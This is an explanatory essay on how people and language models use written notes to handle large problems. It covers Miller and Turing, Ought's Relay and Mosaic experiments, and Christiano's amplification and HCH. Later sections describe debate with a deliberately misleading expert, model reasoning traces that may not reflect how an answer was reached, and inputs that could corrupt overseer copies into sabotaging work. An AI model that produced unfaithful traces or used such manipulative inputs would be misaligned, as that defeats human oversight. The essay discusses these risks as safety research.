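# Written notes and scratchpads as a way for imitators of human reasoning to handle inputs too large for a human mind

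## Working memory, paper and machines trained to imitate people

Working memory is the information a person can hold and manipulate in mind at once, which is only a handful of items. People still manage to audit large companies and construct proofs hundreds of pages long, largely by writing things down. A scratchpad, in the widest sense, is any place outside the mind where a reasoner writes intermediate work and reads it back, such as the margin of an exam paper, a laboratory notebook or a text file.

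Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work in a similar way. On hard problems, they write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. A model of this kind begins as an imitator, trained on human text to produce what a human would produce in the same situation. It can be pictured as a person at a desk with a very large supply of paper. This picture has a long history in the theory of computation, and engineers rely on it when they give a model a notebook or divide a long document among several copies of it. It is an open question how far the comparison holds, because a model can take in far more text at once than any person, and part of its training does not use human examples.

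### How much a person can hold

The familiar figure of seven items comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviewed experiments in which people heard a list at one item per second and then repeated it. They managed about nine binary digits, or about five English monosyllables. If memory held a fixed quantity of information, the gap would be larger. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and a word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10. A memory with room for seven digits (23 bits) would therefore have room for only two or three words. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of items, or "chunks", almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

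People can get around the limit on working memory by packing more into each chunk. A beginner at the telegraph hears separate dots and dashes, but with practice hears letters and then words. Miller also describes the experimenter Sidney Smith, who drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits in a row.

Later estimates are lower. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued from a wide range of data that the real capacity is three to five chunks and that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. The number also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of around eight for digits and close to six for concrete words, but only one or two for pictures of shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure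 the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes. The disagreement hardly matters for long problems, since both four and seven items are far too few.

### A four-digit multiplication

People quickly reach the limit of their working memory when they do arithmetic in their heads. In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2016) gave 47 adults, most of them students in Taiwan, 80 multiplications each to do mentally with no time limit.

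| Problem type | Example | Minimum number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits × 1 digit | 35 × 4 | 2 | 91.7% |
| 3 digits × 1 digit | 356 × 4 | 3 | 86.1% |
| 4 digits × 1 digit | 3567 × 4 | 4 | 72.7% |
| 2 digits × 2 digits | 35 × 67 | 5 | 59.6% |

More steps give more chances to slip, but that explains only part of the drop in accuracy. If every step were as reliable as the steps in the easiest problems (about 96%), people would get the five-step problems right about 80% of the time, but they got only 60% right. The calculation is rough because the step counts ignore carrying. Still, it fits a review of the field, *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, which describes how a person calculating mentally has to store partial results while producing new ones, and how carrying and borrowing add to the load.

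Now take 4,837 × 6,259. The school method needs sixteen single-digit products, which make up four rows:

- 4,837 × 9 = 43,533
- 4,837 × 50 = 241,850
- 4,837 × 200 = 967,400
- 4,837 × 6,000 = 29,022,000

The rows add up to 30,274,783. Someone doing this mentally must remember nineteen digits of partial results (not counting trailing zeros) until the final addition, along with the two original numbers. That is well beyond both Miller's estimate and Cowan's.

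On paper, the same person starts with 9 × 7 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. Then 9 × 3 = 27, plus the carried 6 makes 33, so the person writes 3 and carries 3. At each moment the person has to remember only two digits, a carry and the place reached, because everything else is on the page. Longer numbers take more steps but don't increase this load, provided that the person adds up the rows two at a time so that no running total grows large. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers takes 1,600 single-digit products, each as easy as 9 × 7.

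Paper thus removes the limit on how much intermediate work a rule-following task can involve, but working memory still matters. A meta-analysis, *The Relationship between Working Memory and Arithmetic in Primary School Children*, found that children's working memory correlated as closely with written arithmetic as with mental arithmetic. The written tests tended to use harder problems, which may have hidden an advantage for paper. Even on paper, though, a child has to follow the procedure and keep track of their place.

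### Turing's human computer

The general form of this argument comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). At the time, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Turing wanted to know which numbers such a person could compute by following rules, and he justified his construction by remarking that human memory "is necessarily limited".

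Turing's analysis reduces the work to its essentials. The human computer writes symbols from a finite set on paper divided into squares, which can be a single long tape instead of a page. The computer can take in at most a fixed number of squares, B, at one moment. Turing illustrated this limit with a row of fifteen nines and a row of sixteen, which nobody can tell apart at a glance. To compare them, a person has to go figure by figure, perhaps ticking each one off in pencil. The number of distinct "states of mind" is also finite, since an infinite number would include some so alike that the computer would confuse them. A single step changes at most one symbol, or shifts attention to squares within a fixed distance, and possibly changes the state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind together determine what the computer does next.

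Turing could therefore describe a machine that does the work of a human computer, with one internal configuration for each of the person's states of mind. Where a calculation seems to call for more complicated states of mind, the person can write more symbols on the tape instead. The rules can go on the tape too. Turing described a single "universal" machine that reads a description of any other such machine and then does that machine's work.

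A second version of the argument replaces states of mind with written notes. Turing imagined a human computer who does one step at a sitting, leaves a note explaining how to continue, and then goes away and forgets about the work. Each note must contain enough information to do one more step and write the next note. The tape and the note together then record the complete state of the work.

Turing concluded that a machine with finitely many internal configurations and an unlimited tape can produce any sequence of digits that a person can produce by following fixed rules under these conditions. A small, fixed mind with enough paper can therefore compute any computable number, though mathematicians can define some numbers that no amount of paper makes computable. Turing conceded that arguments of this kind are fundamentally appeals to intuition, but his conclusion has become a foundation of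 computer science.

Turing's analysis leaves out time, error and the choice of method, all of which matter to someone with a deadline. At ten seconds a product, the 1,600 products in the forty-digit multiplication take nearly four and a half hours, but the analysis sets no limit on time. The definition of a mechanical method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* requires the right result only if the person carries the method out without error. A careful worker who slips once in a thousand products would get through all 1,600 without a mistake about one time in five. Under the same definition, the method demands no insight or ingenuity, so the definition doesn't cover choosing a method. Adding up 6,259 copies of 4,837 gives the same answer as the school method, and Turing's analysis gives no grounds for preferring either.

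### Notebooks as memory

Philosophers have asked whether paper is part of the mind that uses it. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. Their examples include long multiplication with pen and paper, but the best known is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook. They hold that Otto believed the address before looking, as someone with an ordinary memory would have. Their conditions are that Otto consults the notebook constantly, can get at it easily, trusts its contents without further thought, and consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time, though they are less sure about the last condition. Whether one accepts their conclusion makes no difference to the arithmetic, but the conditions fairly describe what a notebook must offer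 before it can stand in for memory.

Psychologists weigh the benefits of the same habit against its drawbacks. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. According to *Get the unbalance right*, which summarises later experiments, offloading usually improves immediate performance, and people do more of it than they need to. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants copied patterns too large for working memory and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had relied more on the display copied better but remembered less.

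### How a language model comes to reason in writing

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that the human author wrote more likely. By training on an enormous body of writing, the network learns a good deal about the world, because facts and habits of argument help to predict what comes next. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the result as knowledge and reasoning habits compressed into the weights. Developers usually then train the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are recorded examples of human work, such as a question followed by a worked answer. To write, the model chooses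 a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the lengthened text.

In the usual design, the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that has to state the product of 4,837 and 6,259 immediately must therefore find the first digit in one pass through the network. If it first writes out the four rows of the long multiplication, each token requires only a small step, and later steps can use the written results. A chain of thought is the intermediate work a model writes before its answer. A reasoning trace is the full record of a person's or model's intermediate work on one problem.

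The question, any documents that come with it, and the chain of thought so far must all fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can read at one step.

Models are no longer trained only by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times without an example to copy, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. This can add behaviour that nobody demonstrated. When the reward depends only on the answer, a reasoning trace that doubles back a dozen times, or uses a shorthand no teacher would accept, gets the same reward as a tidy one that reaches the same answer. The model's traces may keep looking human for a long time because it started from human ways of working, but nothing in the reward keeps them that way.

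A model with a whole book in its window can see more at once than a person at a desk, but it keeps less between sessions. Turing's computer sees at most B squares at a time, whereas the model can draw on any sentence of the book at every step, though it may not use that sentence well. An ordinary model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it keeps nothing between sessions except text. Zhou and colleagues list the finite window and weak or absent memory between sessions among the basic shortcomings of an unaided model. A person who spends a month on one problem learns to work in larger chunks, like Miller's telegraph operator, while the model starts each session as it was on the first day, plus whatever notes someone has put in front of it. In this respect it closely resembles Turing's forgetful computer who does one step at a sitting, except that the model can take in the entire notebook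 before each step.

The usual remedy is a memory scaffold, software that lets a model save text outside its context window and retrieve it later. Zhou and colleagues argue that such aids change the task but not the underlying ability. They give the example of a shopping list, which does not improve the shopper's memory but replaces recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them. Offloading looks better for a model than for a person, because it can weaken a person's long-term memory of the material, whereas the model would not have formed one anyway.

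### Inputs that nobody demonstrated

An imitator learns to do what a human would do in the same situation, but demonstrations exist only for situations that a human could handle. No one has read a ten-million-word archive in one sitting and then answered a question about it. Historians do work through archives of that size over years, but they mostly publish the finished book and little of the note-taking that led to it. A model given such an input therefore has no recorded human answer to copy, and its behaviour must come from somewhere else.

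The model may have learned a general rule from small cases that carries over to larger ones. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that a finite rulebook that lets its user answer any arithmetic question must contain a method, because there are infinitely many such questions and the book cannot list all the answers. The argument is sound, but it assumes a rulebook that already gets every sum right, and training on short sums may not produce one. Choi also describes an electronic circuit built to add numbers of a certain width, which is always correct within that width but must be replaced by a bigger circuit for wider sums. The circuit and the general method give identical answers on short sums and differ only on longer ones. Researchers therefore test for length generalization, meaning correct performance on problems longer than any seen in training.

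Another approach, known as amplification, is to cut a large input into pieces that a person could have handled and give each piece to a separate copy of the imitator. Each copy then stays within the range of the demonstrations, although the plan for dividing the work and recombining the results may not. A third approach is reinforcement learning, in which developers can reward success on large inputs directly and accept whatever procedure emerges. Without any of these, the model still produces an output, which depends on how the network happens to behave outside the range of its training.

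These routes differ in how much of the person with paper survives in them. Three questions bring out the difference:

- Could a person with paper carry out each step? In column multiplication the answer is yes. When a model states a long product in a single pass, there are no written steps for anyone to carry out.
- Would a person choose the procedure? Nobody would multiply by adding 4,837 to itself thousands of times, although every one of those additions is within a child's reach.
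- Could a person check the record? The school method leaves four rows that anyone can verify in a few minutes. A record of 6,259 additions is just as open to inspection, and few people would get to the end of it.

The last question has a further difficulty, which is that correct working doesn't always show how an answer was reached. A pupil can copy the answer from a neighbour and make up the working afterwards. Every line may be correct, and checking it will confirm the answer, but not how the pupil got it. A model's trace can mislead in the same way if the network reaches its answer by some other route and writes out steps that played no part in it.

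## Programmers solving problems in ten-minute turns with shared notes

Turing's forgetful computer does one step at a sitting and leaves a note for the next sitting. Because the computer follows fixed rules, the note only has to record how far the work has got. Most hard problems also require someone to find a method and notice when it has gone wrong. In the autumn of 2018, the research nonprofit Ought tried this arrangement on such problems in an experiment called Relay, with a different programmer at each sitting.

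### The Relay experiment

The programmer Buck Shlegeris proposed the idea as a game. The first player gets an email containing a hard programming problem and has ten minutes to write an email for the second player. New players keep taking turns until someone solves the problem. Shlegeris imagined that the email would carry a running list of jobs, such as investigating one approach and summarising how promising it looked, and that some players might only condense earlier memos. He expected turns of ten seconds to be hopeless and turns of two weeks to be much easier. Some work, such as building the visible part of a web application, might take less than twice as long as usual in ten-minute turns, but translating a complicated sentence into idiomatic French might be impossible in any number of turns.

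Relay replaced the email with a code editor and a shared Google document for notes. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, took the problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. One easy problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem. Every ten minutes a new player took over the document and the code, until someone computed an answer the website accepted. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and expected a relay to be substantially slower.

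In all, 103 programmers volunteered and put in 48 hours of work. They began 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four.

Some chains worked well. On a problem called Prize Strings, the players built quickly on one another's work and had the right answer after three turns. Seven people made progress on Empty Chairs without finishing it. Thirteen turns on A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was wrong by one part in a hundred million, so the problem still counted as unsolved.

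### A bug that outlasted 41 players

The longest chain had 41 players, which comes to nearly seven hours of work if each used the full turn. Their problem, Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, was to count the pandigital step numbers below 10<sup>40</sup>. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9.

Listing the candidates one at a time would take too long. The solution in *Problem 178* builds numbers digit by digit, tracking only which digits have appeared, which digit comes next, and how many are still to come. It stores the digits that have appeared as a bitmask, a row of ten true-or-false entries, one per digit.

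The relay's program had one wrong line, which set the entry for a number's first digit to false, as though that digit had not appeared. For 9876543210, the only pandigital step number with ten digits, the program would start at 9 without recording it, record 8 down to 0, and then reject the number for lacking a 9. The error would not affect most numbers. A number that starts with 4 has to reach both 0 and 9 in steps of one, so it must pass through 4 again, and the program would record it then. The same is true of every first digit from 1 to 8. If the rest of the code was sound, the program missed only the numbers that start with 9 and never return to it. It would run normally and print a large, believable total that was too small.

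Project Euler players learn only whether an answer is right. To find the fault, a newcomer had to learn what a pandigital step number was, read the notes, work out what the bitmask did in someone else's code, and then check each line. An hour would have been enough, but this is hard to do in ten minutes, and the next player had to start again from the beginning. Forty-one short readings could replace one long reading only if the players wrote down what they had checked.

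A small test with ten-digit numbers would have exposed the error, because the correct count is 1 and a program with this fault would give 0. The organisers thought the bug probably contributed to the chain's failure. Ought later listed tests for parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed to help, and observed that players found it hard to trust code from strangers, who sometimes introduced bugs.

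### What the players invented

The players developed their own conventions for the notes. They put labels in square brackets and struck out dead ends so the next person could see what to skip. On one problem, Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the document became so messy that some players spent their turns cleaning it up and writing clear next steps. According to Ought, it also helped to restate the problem in simpler terms and to keep a task list that separated jobs ready to start from jobs that were still too vague. Players usually needed several turns to learn that the group did better when they made the next player's work easier than when they tried to get as far as possible themselves.

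One participant later described finding a ten-page document that recorded everything tried so far but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when the notes gave a specific job. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Finding a bug is rarely that kind of job, because it often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

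A critic of the approach has passed on a harsher account from another participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and that progress did not accumulate. According to this participant, one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This second-hand account does not fit the Prize Strings chain, but it is consistent with a difficulty Ought acknowledged. The players differed greatly in skill, and some could not have solved these problems alone, so the ten-minute limit was not necessarily the reason when one of their turns achieved nothing.

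### The factored cognition hypothesis

Relay was part of a larger project in which Ought (2018) wanted to know whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for workers "who don't know the big picture". The factored cognition hypothesis is that they can, by splitting a task into subtasks, and those into further subtasks, until each piece is easy and can be done without knowing the context. Part of a physics problem, for example, should make sense to someone who doesn't know the problem is about physics. Ordinary teams also divide work, but their members usually know what they are working on.

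The hypothesis matters for imitators because researchers can record thousands of people working for ten minutes, but not for ten years. If long problems can be solved in ten-minute pieces, an imitator trained on short demonstrations could take them on through amplification.

Turing's argument already shows that forgetful workers can carry out any procedure that someone has written down in small enough steps. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this in practice with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Elkins answered by hand the questions needed to evaluate two small expressions, and software that reused those answers could then evaluate every other expression in the language. It is much less clear whether people who each see only a fragment of the problem can come up with the procedure. Relay was a loose test of that, since every player could read the original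 problem and the group could organise itself as it liked.

### Judging one step without seeing the rest

A second piece of software, Mosaic, arranged a question as a tree of subquestions and showed each participant only one of them. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people in each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants generally had 90 seconds per subquestion. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

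In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to checking them. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and that splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subquestions. The trees for checking were also large. In one design, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers of two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead. Each question the judge asked the experts became a new problem for another judge. One tree was still unfinished after 22 participants had worked on 42 subquestions over more than two months.

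Ought (2020) next reported an experiment with much smaller trees. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each with supporting quotes, and a second expert added quotes as rebuttals. Each judge saw a single step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgments.

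| What the judges had to go on | Accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 11 | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step per judge | 10 of 11 | 42% | 69% |

The judges could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones without seeing the whole. However, the figures overstate the method's accuracy because the researchers chose the passing marks after seeing the data. With a different passing mark, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results did not show that adding subclaims worked better than using quotes alone. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and the arguments, knowing what the experiment was for.

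The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults in their twenties. A reader of the full review could work this out from scattered details, such as one character's college degree, but no 200-character quote could convey them. The judges could not know what they were missing. The researchers examined nine arguments that judges had wrongly accepted, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. Ought stopped this line of experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

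### How far the Relay results go

The organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than individuals on Project Euler problems. Even this conclusion relies on an estimate of how long one person would take, because nobody tested a matched group of people working alone.

The programmers also spent little time on each problem. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems averages 72 minutes each, which is within the range estimated for a single programmer. Many of the relays thus stopped around when someone working alone might have been finishing, so their failure is weak evidence of what a longer relay could do. An interim count by Ought gives 281 turns among 98 users, or about three each, which is roughly the number of turns people needed to get a feel for the game. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the failure of the 41-turn chain, which had several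 times as long as the solo estimate, but that was only one chain.

Relay does show where a chain of workers with short turns can get stuck. Each new worker has to read the notes before doing anything useful, so people with ten-minute turns can't make progress on a problem whose notes take ten minutes to read. Workers also inherit mistakes in the notes, and those without time to recheck the work have little choice but to accept them.

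### Later relays of people and models

A later study, *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), did include a solo comparison. It divided 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and could revise the message inherited from the previous player. The chains learned about as fast as individuals who played alone with unlimited lives. Messages grew from a median of two sentences to six, and when one player did badly the next often recovered, because the useful advice was still there. Useful notes were easier to write here than in Relay, since the rules of a simple game fit in a few sentences and every player could test the advice at once by playing.

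Chains of language models have done worse than a single model working alone. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. A single model played eight lives and remembered everything, while a chain of eight played one life each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested learned less in the chain, which typically knew as much after eight lives as the solo player did after about four. A 300-character note could state all the rules of any world, so the length limit was not the main cause. When the note writer could reread the full record of earlier lives, 70% and 82% of the loss disappeared for the two strongest models on the ten worlds where each had lost most. Otherwise the writer had only the previous note and one life to work from, so a clue whose meaning depended on several lives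 was left out of the notes before any model understood it. The same can happen when a single model restarts from its own summaries.

False statements were rare in these notes but usually went uncorrected. With the same two models, the next writer corrected a false statement only 16% and 20% of the time and repeated it 60% and 49% of the time. Asking the writers to mark what they had verified did not help. A different remedy is to give checking its own turn, as in *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026), where one model can extract data, a second can audit it and a third can compute the answer.

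The later study closest to Relay uses real programming work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a model partway through 75 coding tasks and had a successor take over, either with the files alone or with some account of what had happened. Written notes cut the successor's median number of actions by 20 to 46%, and the full log cut it by 57 to 59%. The effect on success was smaller. When the same model took over from itself, it solved 46% of the tasks from the files alone and 51% with notes. Successors with only the files had the most work when the interruption came just after an attempt to fix a failed test, because the files did not show what had failed or why the code had changed.

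Reading limits models much less than it limited Relay's players. The full logs in KC and Budathoki's experiment had a median starting length of about 87,000 characters, far more than a person could read in ten minutes, yet the successors still worked faster with them. In Liu's worlds, a fresh model with the complete record did about as well as one that had played every life itself. A chain of models can therefore pass on the entire raw record, as long as it fits in the context window.

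## A human overseer who reads a large input in small pieces

In Relay, every player could read the original problem. Two years earlier, the researcher Paul Christiano had described a stricter division of labour, in which each worker sees only a few words at a time and passes the rest along unread. The workers are copies of one person, or of a model that imitates that person. Christiano hoped to use them to train AI systems on tasks too large for anyone to demonstrate or judge.

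### Amplification and its limit

People can train a model by demonstrating a task or by judging the model's attempts. Neither works if the task is too complicated for a person to evaluate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification as an alternative, which builds up the training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. (Shlegeris also came up with the game behind Relay.)

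The simplest version uses only imitation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a person answers a question with the help of a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), give the person the improved M as an assistant, and train M again on the person's new answers.

Suppose the person always asks ten subquestions and the model imitates them perfectly. The model first learns to answer as one person working alone. After one round it answers like a person with ten assistants, and after two rounds like a person whose ten assistants each have ten of their own, 111 people in all. After six rounds it does the work of more than a million people, although the person who supplies the demonstrations still does only one person's share.

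Christiano named the limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Hubinger notes that training would reach this limit only with infinite data, model size and time. HCH is useful for asking what amplification could achieve at best. It is appealing for imitators because every node in this tree of copies is a person answering a question of ordinary size, which people can demonstrate.

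### A contract that nobody reads

A question's input can be too long for the person at the top of the tree to read. Christiano's method for this case, meta-execution, replaces the input with a message made of text and pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [contract], that stands for another message without showing its contents. A worker can look at the message a pointer stands for, start a fresh copy of itself, send a copy a message that contains pointers, or reply.

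Suppose a supply contract has 1,000 clauses, and the buyer wants to cancel because a delivery came twelve days late. The work might go like this:

1. The first worker sees "A delivery came twelve days late. Under [contract], may the buyer cancel?" and asks a fresh copy, "Which clauses of [contract] let the buyer cancel over a late delivery?"
2. The copy looks at [contract] and sees "a document with first half [A] and second half [B]". It sends the same question about [A] to one new copy and about [B] to another, and these divide their halves in turn.
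3. After ten halvings, each copy at the bottom has one clause. One copy reads "The buyer may cancel if a delivery is more than ten Working Days late" and replies that its clause qualifies. The replies travel back up, and the first worker receives a pointer to that clause.
4. The first worker opens the clause and asks what "Working Days" means in [contract]. A new search finds a definition that leaves out weekends. Twelve days in a row contain at most ten working days, so this clause does not let the buyer cancel.
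5. The first worker asks whether anything in [contract] changes the effect of [clause], hears that nothing does, and answers no.

Each search uses about 2,000 copies, half to read single clauses and half to divide the text and combine the replies. To limit the computation, Christiano suggested giving the first worker a budget of, say, a billion operations. Looking at or sending a message uses one operation, and a worker who asks for help has to hand over part of the remaining budget.

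Nobody can edit an existing message. A worker who asks for a sorted list gets a new list, and the old one doesn't change. Unlike Relay's players, workers therefore don't share a document, and each only has to give a good answer to the message in view.

A person could carry out all of these steps, but no lawyer would choose to work this way. A lawyer would turn to the section on termination and would know from other contracts where exceptions tend to be. The copies have the same experience but little chance to use it, so step 5 is the weak point. A clause about shipping might say that goods count as delivered when they leave the warehouse. That could change the answer without mentioning lateness or cancellation, and the copy who reads it alone would have to see the connection. Ought's judges made this kind of mistake with film reviews, where they could not tell that important evidence was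 missing.

### How much the overseer may see

In the contract example, the first worker opened a whole clause. Whether that should be allowed depends on what kind of person does the work. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, found two different descriptions of this person, the overseer, in the discussion of Christiano's ideas.

A high-bandwidth overseer gets between fifteen minutes and a day, and reads as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can only process inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to replies from other copies as well as to the original question, and anything larger has to be passed as a pointer.

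Christiano guessed that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10<sup>30</sup> probably unsafe, and was unsure about the range between. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10,000 × 10,000 = 10<sup>8</sup> possibilities, so the safe overseer could read any two-word phrase but not every three-word phrase. Saunders gives several such conversions:

| Kind of input | 10<sup>8</sup> possibilities | 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities |
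|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

Typical English allows more words because most combinations of words never occur in it. Eight decimal digits also give 10<sup>8</sup> possibilities, so the safe overseer's limit is close to Miller's seven-digit estimate for working memory. This is a coincidence, because the limit does not depend on how much a person can remember.

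The limit is for security, because some inputs might make the overseer stop cooperating and sabotage the work. Such an input could be a misleading philosophical argument, a threat, or something that distorts judgment as an optical illusion distorts sight. If one copy in a thousand went wrong by chance, the others could outvote it, but copies of the same person share the same weaknesses. An argument that corrupts one copy will also corrupt others, and the first one corrupted can pass it on in a reply. The more copies a problem needs, the more likely one of them is to encounter such an input.

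People could search for these inputs in advance if the set were small enough. Christiano estimated that a tester who produced a query every thirty seconds would get through about 200,000 in a year, and ten testers through two million. Testers who were deliberately looking for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. The ten testers' work for a year would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries. That range includes 10<sup>8</sup>, but no testing programme could come anywhere near 10<sup>30</sup>.

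The limit helps only if large questions really do break down into simpler ones. Christiano sketched a way to measure this. Let µ(Q) be the probability that Christiano, asked to pick a query at random, would pick Q, and let the complexity of Q be −log µ(Q), so that unlikely queries count as complex. Half the time, the random pick consists of thinking up some larger query and taking one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. If a subquestion Q′ could arise from any of the larger queries Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

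µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q<sub>1</sub>) + µ(Q<sub>2</sub>) + …) / 2N

The subquestion "When did [event] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. A subquestion is simpler than the original question if the original contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets, where N is the number of subquestions. With 16 subquestions the threshold is 1/32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

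Saunders concluded that, because the set of possible inputs is finite, someone could record what the overseer does with each one and replace the overseer with the resulting lookup table. At thirty seconds an entry, a table for 10<sup>8</sup> inputs would take about 400 people a year to fill in. Anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do some task should therefore doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

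Turing's human computer works this way with unlimited notes, so the limit doesn't rule out large computations. It remains uncertain whether anyone could fill in the table so that the whole arrangement understands a contract.

### Knowledge that needs the whole task

Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argued that much of what people know would never get into the table. A good translator has learned from many examples how French sentences correspond to English ones, but can't state most of that knowledge as rules. The translator can use it only when shown a sentence in context, so workers who each see two words can't use it even if they have it.

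Christiano had already accepted that the quality of translation would fall, and that after enough rounds the overseer might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Dai argued that the loss would spread to the skills the whole method depends on. To break a request into parts, a worker has to understand what the user meant, notice when the words are ambiguous, and judge what the user would object to. People rely largely on tacit knowledge for these things too, so an overseer restricted to fragments would take requests too literally and misread them without noticing.

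The overseer could try to relearn these skills from outside sources, such as books or other people. Dai thought this would not solve the problem, because learning from a person in large pieces exposes that person to the same attacks, and learning in small pieces loses the same knowledge.

In the exchange that followed, Christiano explained how the meanings of fragments might be combined into the meaning of a sentence. Dai supplied a subtly ambiguous example, in which "some of the undisciplined children in his class" were unable to sit still for longer than a few seconds. One worker considers every way to cut the sentence in two, asks copies of itself what each part could mean, and then asks which combinations of meanings are plausible. The copies cut their parts in the same way. Dai's sentence has 20 words, so if no answers are reused, this produces 3<sup>19</sup> questions about phrases,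 or more than a billion, although the sentence contains only 210 different phrases. Christiano did not mind the number of questions, because trained models would learn to answer the subquestions directly.

The obvious reading is that the class had some undisciplined children and some of those couldn't sit still, but the sentence can also mean that the undisciplined children in general couldn't sit still. Christiano thought the procedure would have to go much deeper to find this second reading, and perhaps search a very large database for similar uses. A fluent reader may notice it at once. The example shows a way to do without tacit knowledge, but replacing even a little of that knowledge takes a lot of work.

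Dai also asked why people were needed if they could not use their natural abilities. They would then be "human transistors", and programmers might as well write the algorithm themselves. Christiano answered that people can do more than hand-written rules even with small inputs and, more importantly, that amplification could turn a hopelessly slow algorithm into a fast model.

That second advantage depends on the model being able to learn every intermediate skill. Dai pointed out that machines had learned to translate by training on pairs of sentences, but had not learned to do linguistics. A method that uses linguistics to translate could therefore fail at a step that is harder to learn than translation itself. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on amplification.

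Saunders concluded that a system with a low-bandwidth overseer would not learn to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the system would learn that explicit reasoning. A commenter replied that people already reason explicitly much of the time, and asked whether someone who breaks a mathematics problem into steps is acting less like a human. The objection is fair for mathematics, but a mathematician can choose when to work in steps and when to trust intuition, while a low-bandwidth overseer must use steps even where intuition works better.

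### An image argued down to one pixel

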